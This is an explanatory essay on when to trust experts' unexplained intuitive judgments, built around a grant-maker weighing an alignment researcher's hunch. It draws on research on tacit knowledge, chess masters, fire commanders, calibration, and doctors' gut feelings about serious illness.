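# When to Defer to Expert Judgment That Rests on Unarticulated Intuition

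## What unarticulated expert judgment is, and what it means to defer to it

An unarticulated expert judgment is a conclusion that an experienced person holds, often confidently, without having stated the reasons for it. Doctors, chess players and scientists all make such judgments. People who lack the expertise have to decide whether to defer. Deferring means changing a belief or an action because of what the expert thinks, beyond what the expert's stated reasons support. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) points out that there are too many important questions for anyone to work them all out alone. They range from whether to floss to how feasible it is to build safe AI with the full range of human abilities. A person can start becoming an expert on perhaps one of them each month or year, and has to defer on the rest for now.

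Suppose a grant-maker is deciding whether to fund a project in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. She calls a senior researcher in the field, who has read the proposal and tells her he is 90% sure the project will fail. She asks why, and he can't tell her; it just looks to him like something that won't work. From her own reading, she would have put the chance of failure at about half.

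So she has his credence, the probability he gives to the claim, but no argument for it. If the 90% comes from twenty years of watching similar projects, she would be foolish to ignore it. But it might also come from a dislike of the applicants' jargon, and over the phone she would hear the same words in the same tone either way.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His earlier *Tacit Knowing* (1962) had already given examples. A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or a completely wrong idea, and still ride well. We recognize a friend's face at a glance, though any description of it would fit millions of strangers. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized the man only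 when he saw a film of him walking. Textbook lists of symptoms are useless to medical students until they have learned to apply them at the bedside.

Unarticulated expert judgment rests on tacit knowledge, which a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi explains this by where we direct our attention. When we recognize a face, we attend to the face but only rely on its features, and we can't attend to a feature and rely on it at the same moment. A batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball, and someone who says "table" twenty times while listening to the sound finds that the word gradually loses its meaning.

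Polanyi also had experimental evidence. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon learned to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables preceded the shock, they named the wrong ones. If a grant-maker presses the researcher for a reason, he may likewise sincerely give her one that had nothing to do with his judgment.

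Polanyi thought such knowledge need not stay hidden. Motion studies, for instance, can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, although nobody acquires the skill just by learning those acts separately. A more serious limit of his examples is that in all of them we already know the knowledge is there, because the bicycle stays up or the shock arrives on cue. They show that the grant-maker shouldn't dismiss the researcher just because he can't explain himself, but they give her no reason to believe him.

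In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how tacit knowledge of building a TEA laser passed between laboratories. The TEA laser is a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. It is hard to build because current tends to arc through gas that dense instead of discharging evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the device in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed people at each, and later visited the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried and the sources included preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone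 who had "all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

The people passing on the skill often didn't know what they were passing on. Long experience let one Canadian scientist notice that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which physicists then thought insignificant. Another laboratory handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group found the machining impossible, but a second group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked. One builder told Collins that he had four theories of how the device worked and that they contradicted each other.

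Collins offered all this as an illustration and said that his field was probably unusually well suited to it, being new and full of visible hardware. He also left open that someone might one day build the laser from written sources alone. Still, the case is useful to anyone deciding whether to defer, because it shows capable scientists whose explanations were poor guides to what they could do. Their success was also easy to check, since a TEA laser either lases or it doesn't, and the grant-maker has no test that clear.

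Herbert Simon, who studied chess masters and other problem solvers, held that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both endorse this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), even though Kahneman had spent his career documenting the errors of intuition and Klein had spent his admiring its successes. On their account, a nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill recognizes the illness the way a small child recognizes a dog, without being able to list the cues.

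In this sense, expert intuition is a judgment that comes to an experienced person's mind without awareness of the cues that produced it. Wrong answers come to mind in the same way. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but nearly everyone first thinks it costs ten. About half the students at the most selective American universities give the wrong answer, as do around 90% at somewhat less selective ones, though a few seconds of checking would expose the mistake. The proposal may have reminded the researcher of a dozen projects that failed because of the same flaw, or of one project run by someone he disliked. His feeling of certainty can't tell even him whether to trust his judgment, because people have no inner marker that distinguishes a skilled intuition from an unskilled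 one.

### Why the expert is silent

A later paper by Collins, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), extended tacit knowledge to include whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or have not, put into words or diagrams. It sorted this knowledge into five kinds. Some of it the owner can show but not describe, some the owner doesn't realize matters, and some, like the ability to speak one's native language grammatically, may be impossible for anyone to spell out. Some goes untold because the two parties focus on different details and neither knows what the other needs to hear. The rest is concealed, either on purpose or because journals lack the space. For the grant-maker, these kinds reduce to three possibilities, and she should respond differently depending on whether the researcher cannot, has not yet, or will not put the knowledge into words.

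If he cannot say, demanding a written argument is likely to get her an invented one. She does better to look for evidence outside his account, such as what he has had the chance to learn and how often he has been right, or to watch him work. Collins describes physicists who went to watch other experts work. For about twenty years a team in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals ring extraordinarily long when struck, with a quality factor (a measure of how slowly the ringing dies) of up to 400 million. No one elsewhere had got above about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the figure. In 1998 members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. The Glasgow group saw no high readings in either place but came away convinced. When the visitor said that a certain change to the apparatus would make things worse, they tried it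 and he was right.

Their trust then survived a failure to match the Russian's claim for a piece of sapphire he had left behind. After three weeks and twenty different ways of suspending it, the Glasgow group could reach only about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that such a sequence would almost count as disproof of a paranormal claim. In June 1999, with the Russian back in Glasgow and a new crystal, the group measured more than 100 million. One case that ended well can't show how often trust of this kind is misplaced. But besides having a good impression of the man, the Glasgow physicists had watched small predictions come true for a week, and the result he was reporting broke no known law.

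Often the expert just hasn't given his reasons yet. He may be busy, or he may have left out the decisive point because it seems too obvious to mention. The easy remedy is to ask him and give him time to answer. Suppose the researcher calls back the next day and explains that the project needs a kind of data that nobody has managed to collect. The grant-maker can now check that for herself, and to the extent that the reason holds up, she no longer needs to defer.

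The expert who will not explain his judgment is a harder case, partly because he may look like one of the others. Nearly everyone Collins interviewed about the TEA laser began by saying that visitors were welcome to look around whenever they wanted. Some admitted only under detailed technical questioning that they answered what visitors asked and volunteered nothing more. One said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The laboratories were in competition, and the smaller ones feared that bigger ones would take their ideas and get ahead. An alignment researcher could have similar motives, or better ones, such as a promise of confidentiality or reluctance to criticize a colleague's competence. The grant-maker can offer to keep what he tells her private, or ask whether he would tell someone they both trust. If he still refuses, she has to consider whether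 his motive for silence also makes his 90% estimate dishonest, as it might if he is applying for the same money rather than sparing a colleague.

None of the three explanations implies that the judgment is any good. People also fall silent about their reasons because they have none.

### What it would mean for the 90% to be good

Probability judgments can be assessed on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right, so claims that a well-calibrated person holds at 80% come true about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone can have either without the other. Imagine two advisers, Ana and Ben, who each judged the same 100 projects, of which 40 went on to fail.

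| Adviser | Stated chance of failure | Number of projects | Number that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| Ben | 90% | 50 | 35 |
| Ben | 60% | 50 | 5 |

Ana gave every project a 40% chance of failing, and 40% of them failed. She is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because she never told a weak project from a strong one. Ben is badly calibrated. Only 70% of the projects he gave a 90% chance of failing did fail, and only 10% of those he gave a 60% chance. But he sorted the projects well, so a grant-maker who has his record would much prefer his forecasts to Ana's. She can read his "90%" as 70% and his "60%" as 10%. Without the record, she would believe his numbers and turn down projects that deserved money.

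The researcher who says "90%" is therefore promising two things, that his nineties come true nine times in ten and that he can tell this project from others. The second promise is easy to overlook. If nine in ten projects of this type fail anyway, he could be perfectly calibrated without having opened the proposal. (There are formulas that score both qualities at once; they belong with the forecasters' records.)

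### What the grant-maker might be deferring about

If she decides that he deserves some deference, she might adopt his credence, follow his advice, or take his opinion as a reason to look further. These responses can lead to different decisions about the same project.

Adopting the credence is the version that philosophers have made most precise. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts from a weather forecaster: if she puts the chance of rain at 60%, so does he. Write P for the listener's probabilities, P′ for the advisor's, and H for any claim in the advisor's field. Complete deference then means that

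P(H | the advisor has P′) = P′(H).

In words, the listener adopts the advisor's probability on learning it. Elga points out that this combines deference to the advisor's information with deference to her judgment, the way she forms opinions from that information. When the listener knows something relevant that the advisor doesn't, he can defer to her judgment without deferring to her information. If Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds and a forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, he should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than 5%. This changes the right-hand side to P′(H | X), where X is the listener's extra information. The grant-maker may be in this position. If the applicants have told her that a second team has already got part of the method to work, she should ask the researcher what probability he would give in light of that, and treat his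 original 90% as out of date.

Even so, Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. Listeners would stop deferring to a forecaster who predicted a rain of eggplants, and they can't be certain of their own skill at picking advisors. He leaves aside the question of how to judge an advisor's competence, which he considers huge and different from field to field.

Advice, unlike a probability, reflects the adviser's view of what is worth doing as well as what is likely. Suppose the project costs $100,000 and the grant-maker values success at $3 million. A one-in-ten chance of success is then worth $300,000 to her, so she can accept the researcher's 90% in full and still fund the project. If he had told her "don't fund it", he would have been relying on his own view of the costs and the value of success, about which she may know more. *Deference Done Better* (2021) defines deferring to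 someone as preferring to make any decision with that person's opinions in place of one's own. Under this definition, the grant-maker uses the researcher's probabilities but keeps her own view of the stakes. The proposal is meant to handle experts who doubt that they deserve deference, a kind of modesty that breaks the standard formal principles.

At the least, the grant-maker can treat the judgment as worth investigating. *Dangers of deference*, an online essay from 2022, calls this deferring "inquisitively", which means taking the opinion as a challenge and testing it for yourself. The essay gives a good reason to prefer this when there is time. People who borrow an opinion don't get the detailed thinking that produced it, so they don't know how to act on it or when to revise it. If the applicants change their method next month, the grant-maker won't know whether her 90% should fall to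 50% or stay where it is, because she doesn't know the reasons behind it. And if she repeats it to two other funders who repeat it to each other, it may start to look as if four people reached it independently. Investigation takes time and money, though, and she may have to answer the applicants by Friday.

Before she settles on any of these, she should check whether the researcher could have learned to make this kind of judgment, which takes an environment regular enough to learn from and enough practice in it. She should also check whether that skill covers the exact claim he is making. Next, she should look at his record and question him carefully to bring out what she can. She should decide how far to move her own 50%, and what to do about the grant, only after these checks.

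## Check whether the expert could have learned the skill

Chess players have an unusually good chance to learn their skill, which makes them a useful standard for judging the researcher's chance to learn theirs. The rules never change, a strong opponent usually punishes a bad move within the hour, and a serious player gets this feedback thousands of times. Psychologists have been testing chess players since the 1920s, so we know a fair amount about what they learn.

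### What a chess master has learned

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess masters choose moves. He found that they searched much as weaker players did, considering about as many moves, perhaps fewer. But masters thought of good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones. The two groups differed greatly in memory. After looking at an unfamiliar position of 25 pieces for five seconds or less, de Groot's masters and grandmasters could put about 23 or 24 of them back on the right squares.

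In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. They showed the players middle-game positions from real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, for five seconds each. On the first try the master replaced about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the same pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions. So the master's better memory was specific to the kinds of positions that occur in chess games.

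His 16 pieces were far fewer than de Groot's masters had managed, and he complained that some of the positions looked "unreasonable" or stopped halfway through an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions from master games, he got 81% of the pieces right, against 49% for the club player and 33% for the beginner. He recognized four of the nine games, but that hardly helped him.

Chase and Simon's explanation is that everyone can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but a master's items are bigger. If he can remember 20 pieces, each item must be a cluster of four or five, such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it. Through years of practice, he has come to perceive at once what he used to work out by slow, conscious reasoning, and Chase and Simon thought a master was using the word accurately when he said he "sees" the right move.

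Three players is a very small sample, and the finding about random boards turned out to be slightly oversimplified. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 such comparisons and found that the strongest group recalled more than the weakest on random boards in 12 of them. The advantage is small. A player rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, where beginners score below 1000 and grandmasters above 2500, recalls about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one. Players who know many patterns will find a few by chance even on a random board.

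The number of patterns a master knows is less certain. The usual estimate is 50,000, about the size of a college graduate's vocabulary, and Kahneman and Klein give a range of 50,000 to 100,000. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the number could be less than half as large, since a player might store one pattern and reuse it for both colors and for different parts of the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested this with mirror images. Reflecting a position from left to right preserves every attack and defense but puts the pieces on unfamiliar squares, so it shouldn't affect recall if Holding was right. But human players found the reflected positions harder to remember, and recall also fell from about 65% to 53% in a computer simulation that stored patterns along with their squares. Gobet and Simon therefore kept the figure of 50,000,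 though it was only meant as an order of magnitude.

Even if the real number of patterns is 20,000, no chess master could write them all down, so no master could give the full reasons for a move. Learning the patterns takes about ten years of serious play, and we rely on that experience when we defer to a master who can't explain a move.

### How much of the skill works at a glance

If chess skill consisted entirely of recognition, masters should play nearly as well with little time to think. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) examined blitz chess tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' overall ratings.

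That figure measures who beats whom, though, and blitz results would still predict the ratings perfectly if time pressure made everyone worse by the same amount. To find out whether masters need time to think, we have to look at the quality of their moves, which does fall in blitz. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, used a chess program to score the moves of 20 grandmasters who had played the same opponents at both speeds, averaging three minutes per move in one tournament and seven and a half seconds in the other. The share of moves that were mistakes rose from 20% to 27%, and the average mistake grew from the equivalent of about one pawn to about one and a half. Eighteen of the 20 players did worse overall in blitz.

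Vidulich and Tsang also analyzed 11 world championship matches between seven world champions. The players had two and a half hours for their first 40 moves. As the deadline approached, they played faster and made more mistakes, and just after it they slowed down and made fewer. Away from the deadline, the moves they played in under a minute weakened their positions less on average than the ones they thought about, presumably because those positions were easier. They seem to have known when a first impression was usually good enough. Overall, their quick moves were wrong less often than their slow ones, but their quick mistakes tended to be bigger. Some of the quick moves may not have been first impressions, since a player can think during the opponent's turn. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, found a similar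 habit in over 12 million online games. Players spent longer on positions where a deeper search would improve the move, and stronger players did this more.

In a laboratory experiment by Moxley and colleagues (2012), which Vidulich and Tsang describe, chess players had five minutes to find the best move while thinking aloud. The stronger players ended up choosing the first move they had mentioned 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in difficult ones, where their final choices were clearly better than their first ideas. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, object that players in such experiments often study the position for a couple of minutes before mentioning any move, so the first move mentioned isn't a pure intuition. In their own experiment, 63 strong players, some of them among the best in the world, saw each position for five seconds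 and then judged who was ahead and by how much. Skill accounted for 44% of the variance in their errors, so a good deal of chess understanding does arrive within seconds.

The value of a first idea also seems to depend on the person being very skilled. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), weaker players suffered most from time pressure when a position required precise short-term calculation. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated that study with 92 players of mostly club strength and found that the first move they thought of was not reliably better than the second or third. They used only four positions, so this is suggestive at best. Outside chess, *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) found similar evidence in judging basketball and spotting counterfeit designer handbags.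 Intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well.

A master's snap judgment is thus evidence, though weaker than his judgment after thinking, especially when the problem is hard. The grant-maker should ask the researcher whether 90% was his reaction to the first page or his estimate after an hour with the proposal.

### Fire commanders

Gary Klein found something like the chess master's skill in commanders of firefighting crews. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), the research team interviewed commanders about difficult, nonroutine incidents and examined 156 points at which a commander had made a decision. At more than 80% of these points, the commander had recognized the situation as a typical one and had known what to do in situations of that kind. The team had expected commanders to narrow their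 choices to two and compare them, but found signs of any such comparison at fewer than 12% of the points.

From these interviews Klein's team built the recognition-primed decision model, which goes as follows.

1. The commander recognizes the fire as an instance of a familiar type.
2. That brings one plausible course of action to mind.
3. He imagines carrying it out in this particular building, looking for the point where it would go wrong.
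4. If he finds no serious problem, he gives the order. If he finds one, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't easily fix it he moves on to the next most plausible plan and imagines that.

The third step is deliberate, so the model isn't a theory of pure gut feeling. But recognition determines which plan the commander examines first and lets him act without drawing up a list of options.

Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* retells the best-known case. A lieutenant's crew was spraying a fire in the corner of a living room, but the water had no effect. He noticed that the room had become much hotter and strangely quiet, and he ordered everyone out "without knowing why". The floor collapsed a minute after they had assembled outside.

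This story calls for caution because a lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house that then stayed standing would be less likely to come up in an interview about critical incidents. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and a history of success, and seldom score their decisions against an independent standard. So the fire study is much better evidence of how commanders decide than of how often they are right. We have reason to expect them to be good because fires follow physical laws, there are usually signs before a building collapses, and a commander finds out quickly whether he was wrong.

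### Two conditions, and a feeling that isn't one of them

Kahneman and Klein turned this reason into a general test of whether an intuition is skilled. The judgment must concern a high-validity environment, where observable cues are reliably linked to what happens next or to the results of possible actions. The expert must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. People with enough talent will then eventually become skilled.

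A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the better bet wins more often in the long run, and that is enough to learn from. Kahneman and Klein give the prices of individual stocks as an example of low validity. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, people would already have bought it and raised its price. Firefighters can also face a situation that follows regular patterns they've had no chance to learn, such as how structural steel behaves in a skyscraper fire after losing its heat shielding.

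The expert's confidence is no substitute for either condition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how he would do. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate. He later named this the illusion of validity. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence comes largely from how consistent the evidence is, regardless of its quality. If three friends tell the researcher that the applicants are careless, he will feel confident that it's true, even if all three heard it from the same disgruntled colleague.

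Klein noticed that some professionals, such as weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, typically resist giving opinions outside their area and will name someone who knows more. They have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. An expert who sometimes says "I can't tell" therefore deserves a little more trust when he says he can, though he may still misjudge where his skill ends.

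### Which professions pass

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on how well experienced professionals perform. Kahneman and Klein summarize what he found.

| Performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
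| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau then looked for what separated the professions that performed well from those that performed poorly. His list included predictable outcomes, ample experience, good feedback and a subject that stays the same, such as a soil sample rather than a psychiatric patient. The list fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions well, but Shanteau drew it from the same professions it explains, so the fit is weaker support than a successful prediction about a new profession would be.

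The professions with mixed results matter most to anyone deciding whether to defer. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others, a pattern they call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a company will sell its products but not whether its shares are underpriced.

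The analyst's case is particularly easy to misjudge because she does know a great deal about the company. She uses the same knowledge to answer both questions, and her successes with the first make her feel qualified to answer the second. Neither she nor her clients can easily see where her skill stops. The limit is easier to see in chess. When Chase and Simon scrambled the same pieces on the same board, the master lost nearly all of his advantage in memory.

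### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Practice can also make people worse. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is prompt and representative, from "wicked" ones, where it is missing, delayed or misleading. One of his examples, taken from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor who became known for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected the patients he suspected and made his own predictions come true.

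This doctor would have passed a careless check. He had seen many patients, soon learned the outcomes, and had an excellent record. But his feedback was unreliable because his judgment helped produce the outcome. Nobody learned what would have happened to the patients if he had not touched them.

Milder versions are common. Suppose that whenever the senior researcher calls a project hopeless, funders turn it down and good students avoid it. Some of those projects will fail for lack of money and staff, and he'll remember having predicted it. Or suppose nobody carries out the projects he rejects. He will see some of the projects he favored fail, but he will never find out which of the rejected ones would have succeeded. Twenty years of this experience could leave him much too pessimistic.

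### Five questions

The grant-maker can ask about the researcher's experience over the phone, though she can't measure the validity of an environment that way. People can usually answer factual questions about their past even when they can't explain their intuitions.

1. Is there anything to learn? There should be some reason to think that things an expert can observe now are linked to how the case turns out.
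2. How many attempts has he made? Only judgments whose outcomes he learned should count. If he has read 200 proposals and knows what became of 12 of them, he has had 12 lessons.
3. How soon did he know the outcome, and how clearly? Feedback that comes five years later is hard to connect with whatever he noticed at the time, and if the outcome is open to argument he can usually argue that he was right.
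4. Did he see the failures? This includes the good options he rejected as well as the bad ones he approved, and it includes asking whether his own verdict changed the result.
5. Is today's task the same task? It has to be the same kind of case and the same question about it.

Here are the answers for a chess master recommending a move and for a stock picker who has chosen 20 stocks a year for 15 years, expecting each to beat the market.

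| Question | Chess master | Stock picker |
|---|---|---|
| Anything to learn? | Yes. The rules are fixed, and better moves reliably lead to better results. | Very little from public information, which the price already reflects. |
| Attempts | Thousands of games, with dozens of decisions in each. | About 300 picks. |
| Speed and clarity of outcome | Minutes or hours, and a lost queen is hard to argue with. | A year for each pick. The price is exact, but luck accounts for most of its movement. |
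| Failures seen? | Yes. Opponents exploit them, and he can study the moves he rejected. | She sees the losers she bought. She could look up the stocks she passed over but may not. |
| Same task? | Yes, for a position from an ordinary game. | Yes, if the question is about stocks. |

The master passes every question, so it makes sense to take his move seriously even if he says only that it looks right. But he fails the fifth question if someone asks him how to run a company because they think business is like chess.

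The stock picker fails the first question. She does respectably on the other four, which are about her experience, but more practice can't make up for that failure. Suppose 1,024 people pick stocks by flipping coins, each with an even chance of beating the market in any year. After ten years, we should expect one of them to have beaten it every time. That person will have no skill, despite a perfect record and a theory of how she did it. Kahneman and Klein point out that people who succeed by luck in this way are prone to overconfidence and are common in finance.

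It may be possible to learn something about picking stocks, but it could take decades. Suppose a stock picker has found a faint cue that makes her right 55% of the time. She would need about 400 independent picks before her record stood two standard errors above a coin-flipper's. At 20 picks a year, that would take 20 years, and by then the market may have changed. This is a problem for her as well as her clients, because she has to learn from the same picks which of her hunches work. The number of attempts needed to learn a skill therefore depends on how strong the cues are. A child can learn what a dog looks like from a few dogs, but someone working with weak cues may need more cases than a career contains.

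### Can we tell whether an environment is regular without a track record?

This check is supposed to come before we look at the expert's record, but often the only way to find out whether an environment is regular is to see whether anybody can predict it. Kahneman and Klein admit that the validity of an environment isn't always easy to determine. Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasters took some 15 years, and nobody knew in advance how it would come out.

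The objection is partly right, but it doesn't make the check useless. Regularity is a property of the environment, so another person's track record can reveal it. If a few radiologists can detect a certain tumor on scans, then the scans contain the cue, and a newcomer with enough practice could have learned it too. If a statistical formula can predict an outcome better than chance in new cases, that also shows some regularity exists, even if it's so weak that people rarely learn to use it.

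We can also sometimes judge whether an environment is predictable by reasoning about causes. We expect warning signs before a building collapses because we know roughly how buildings collapse. We expect none before a share price jumps because traders would act on any sign and move the price earlier. Such arguments are fallible, and they're least helpful for new kinds of problems. When experienced people do badly, the environment may be unpredictable, or it may be regular but have given them too little feedback to learn it, in which case better feedback might produce real experts within a few years.

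The grant-maker can answer the questions about practice without knowing whether the environment is regular. It takes five minutes to establish whether the researcher ever found out what happened to the projects he judged. If he never did, he hasn't learned from their outcomes how to judge them, however predictable those outcomes are. Any value his intuition has must then come from somewhere else, such as a related task on which he did get feedback or patterns he picked up from people who had learned them.

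The check is therefore much better at ruling out expertise than at establishing it. People may fail to learn even when both conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn which young players would succeed but still gave too much weight to how a player looked. Passing all five questions is a reason to examine an expert's record.

Most of the judgments a funder or an official faces fall somewhere between chess and the stock market, and Kahneman and Klein disagree about how far to trust intuition there. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that big corporate decisions, such as whether to enter a new market, don't involve high-validity environments but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. He would treat a gut feeling as one important piece of data and then test it deliberately. Kahneman was warier.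 He trusts surgeons, who do the same operation many times and learn what goes wrong, but he grows less trusting the closer a problem is to being unique. Since nobody has practiced on a unique problem, Kahneman's caution seems the better starting point, unless the expert can say which familiar problems the new one resembles and what happened in those.

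## Narrow the claim to the exact task: what clinicians show

Physicians and nurses do well at some tasks and badly at others, so we should assess their intuition one judgment at a time. For example, to learn whether doctors can sense that a child with a fever has a serious infection, we should look for studies in which doctors made that judgment and someone checked the outcome. Medicine has many studies of this kind, and in some of them doctors or nurses recorded an unexplained feeling of unease before anyone knew what would happen to the patient.

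### A feeling about a sick child

About 1 in 200 children who see a family doctor with an acute illness has something serious, and often the typical signs haven't appeared yet. In 2004, researchers in Flanders asked family doctors and community pediatricians to record, at the end of each consultation and before any test results came back, whether the illness seemed serious from the history and examination, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they weren't sure why. A panel that hadn't seen these answers then identified the children who had spent at least 24 hours in hospital with a serious infection. *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reports what happened to the 3,369 children whose illness had not seemed serious.

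| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling, or unsure | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

Doctors had the feeling about two of the six children with serious infections (33%) and about 44 of the 3,363 others (1.3%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5, meaning doctors were 25.5 times as likely to have the feeling about a child with a serious infection as about a child without one. That ratio is very high for something a doctor can't explain.

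Yet only 2 of the 46 alarms were right, or 1 in 23. Before we know about the gut feeling, the odds that one of these children has a serious infection are 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560. Multiplying by 25.5 brings them to about 1 to 22, so a serious infection is about 25 times more likely once we know the clinician has the feeling, but still unlikely.

A hunch about something rare can therefore be very informative and still probably wrong. The grant-maker, by contrast, already thought the project had an even chance of failing, so a hunch with the same likelihood ratio would raise her estimate from 50% to 96%. We have no evidence that the researcher's hunches are anywhere near that good, but it would be a mistake to dismiss them just because doctors' alarms are usually false.

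The doctors shouldn't ignore their own alarms either. Acting on every one would mean 22 false alarms for each infection caught, which is worthwhile if the action is a second look but not if it is a week in hospital. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and careful instructions to the parents about what to watch for. They don't recommend that inexperienced doctors refer every child who worries them to hospital, which could send large numbers of healthy children to emergency departments.

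The figure of 25.5 depends on just two children, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. About 1 alarm in 72 would be right at the low end, and about 1 in 8 at the high end. Doctors also referred children more often when they had the feeling, so extra hospital tests may have influenced who was admitted.

Much of the doctors' gut feeling came from the parents. When a parent said that this illness was different from earlier ones, the odds that the doctor would have a gut feeling were about 36 times higher, other things being equal. Someone who defers to the doctor here is therefore partly deferring to a parent who knows how the child usually behaves when ill. Senior doctors had gut feelings less often than junior ones, but no more accurately. Van den Bruel and colleagues suspect that experienced doctors come to treat the cues as part of the ordinary examination.

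Later studies were less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (2018) followed 8,394 English children with coughs and chest infections. Clinicians tended to have a gut feeling when they noticed signs such as wheezing, fast breathing or pallor. After the researchers adjusted for those signs, the feeling no longer predicted which children would come back sicker. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (2019), a study of children with fever, a doctor's alarm was of limited use in predicting serious bacterial infections, especially if the doctor was still in training. A doctor's feeling that the illness would pass by itself did predict that the child had no such infection.

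Even "doctors' gut feelings about sick children" is too broad a category to trust or distrust. The value of such a feeling depends on which children the doctor was seeing, what outcome he had in mind, and what he has already told us. If he has mentioned the pallor and the fast breathing, his unease may add nothing to them.

### The same doctors and cancer

Cancer is harder for family doctors to learn to recognize. Most see only a handful of new cases a year, the early symptoms are common in healthy people, and the diagnosis may come months after the visit. Still, their gut feelings carry some information. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) pooled four studies with more than 17,000 patients. Doctors later found cancer in 199 of the 3,155 patients about whom they'd had a gut feeling (6.3%) and in 249 of the 14,265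 others (1.7%). Averaged across the studies, the odds of cancer were about four times as high when the doctor had a gut feeling.

The results of the four studies varied considerably, mainly because of a Danish study whose patients had already been referred for possible serious illness. In that study, cancer turned up in 24% of patients when a gut feeling had strongly influenced the referral and in 14% of the rest. In the other three studies combined, the figures were 4.5% and 0.8%. A gut feeling was much more likely to be right among the referred patients, but the relative difference in cancer rates was smaller, presumably because their symptoms had already given the doctors good reasons to worry.

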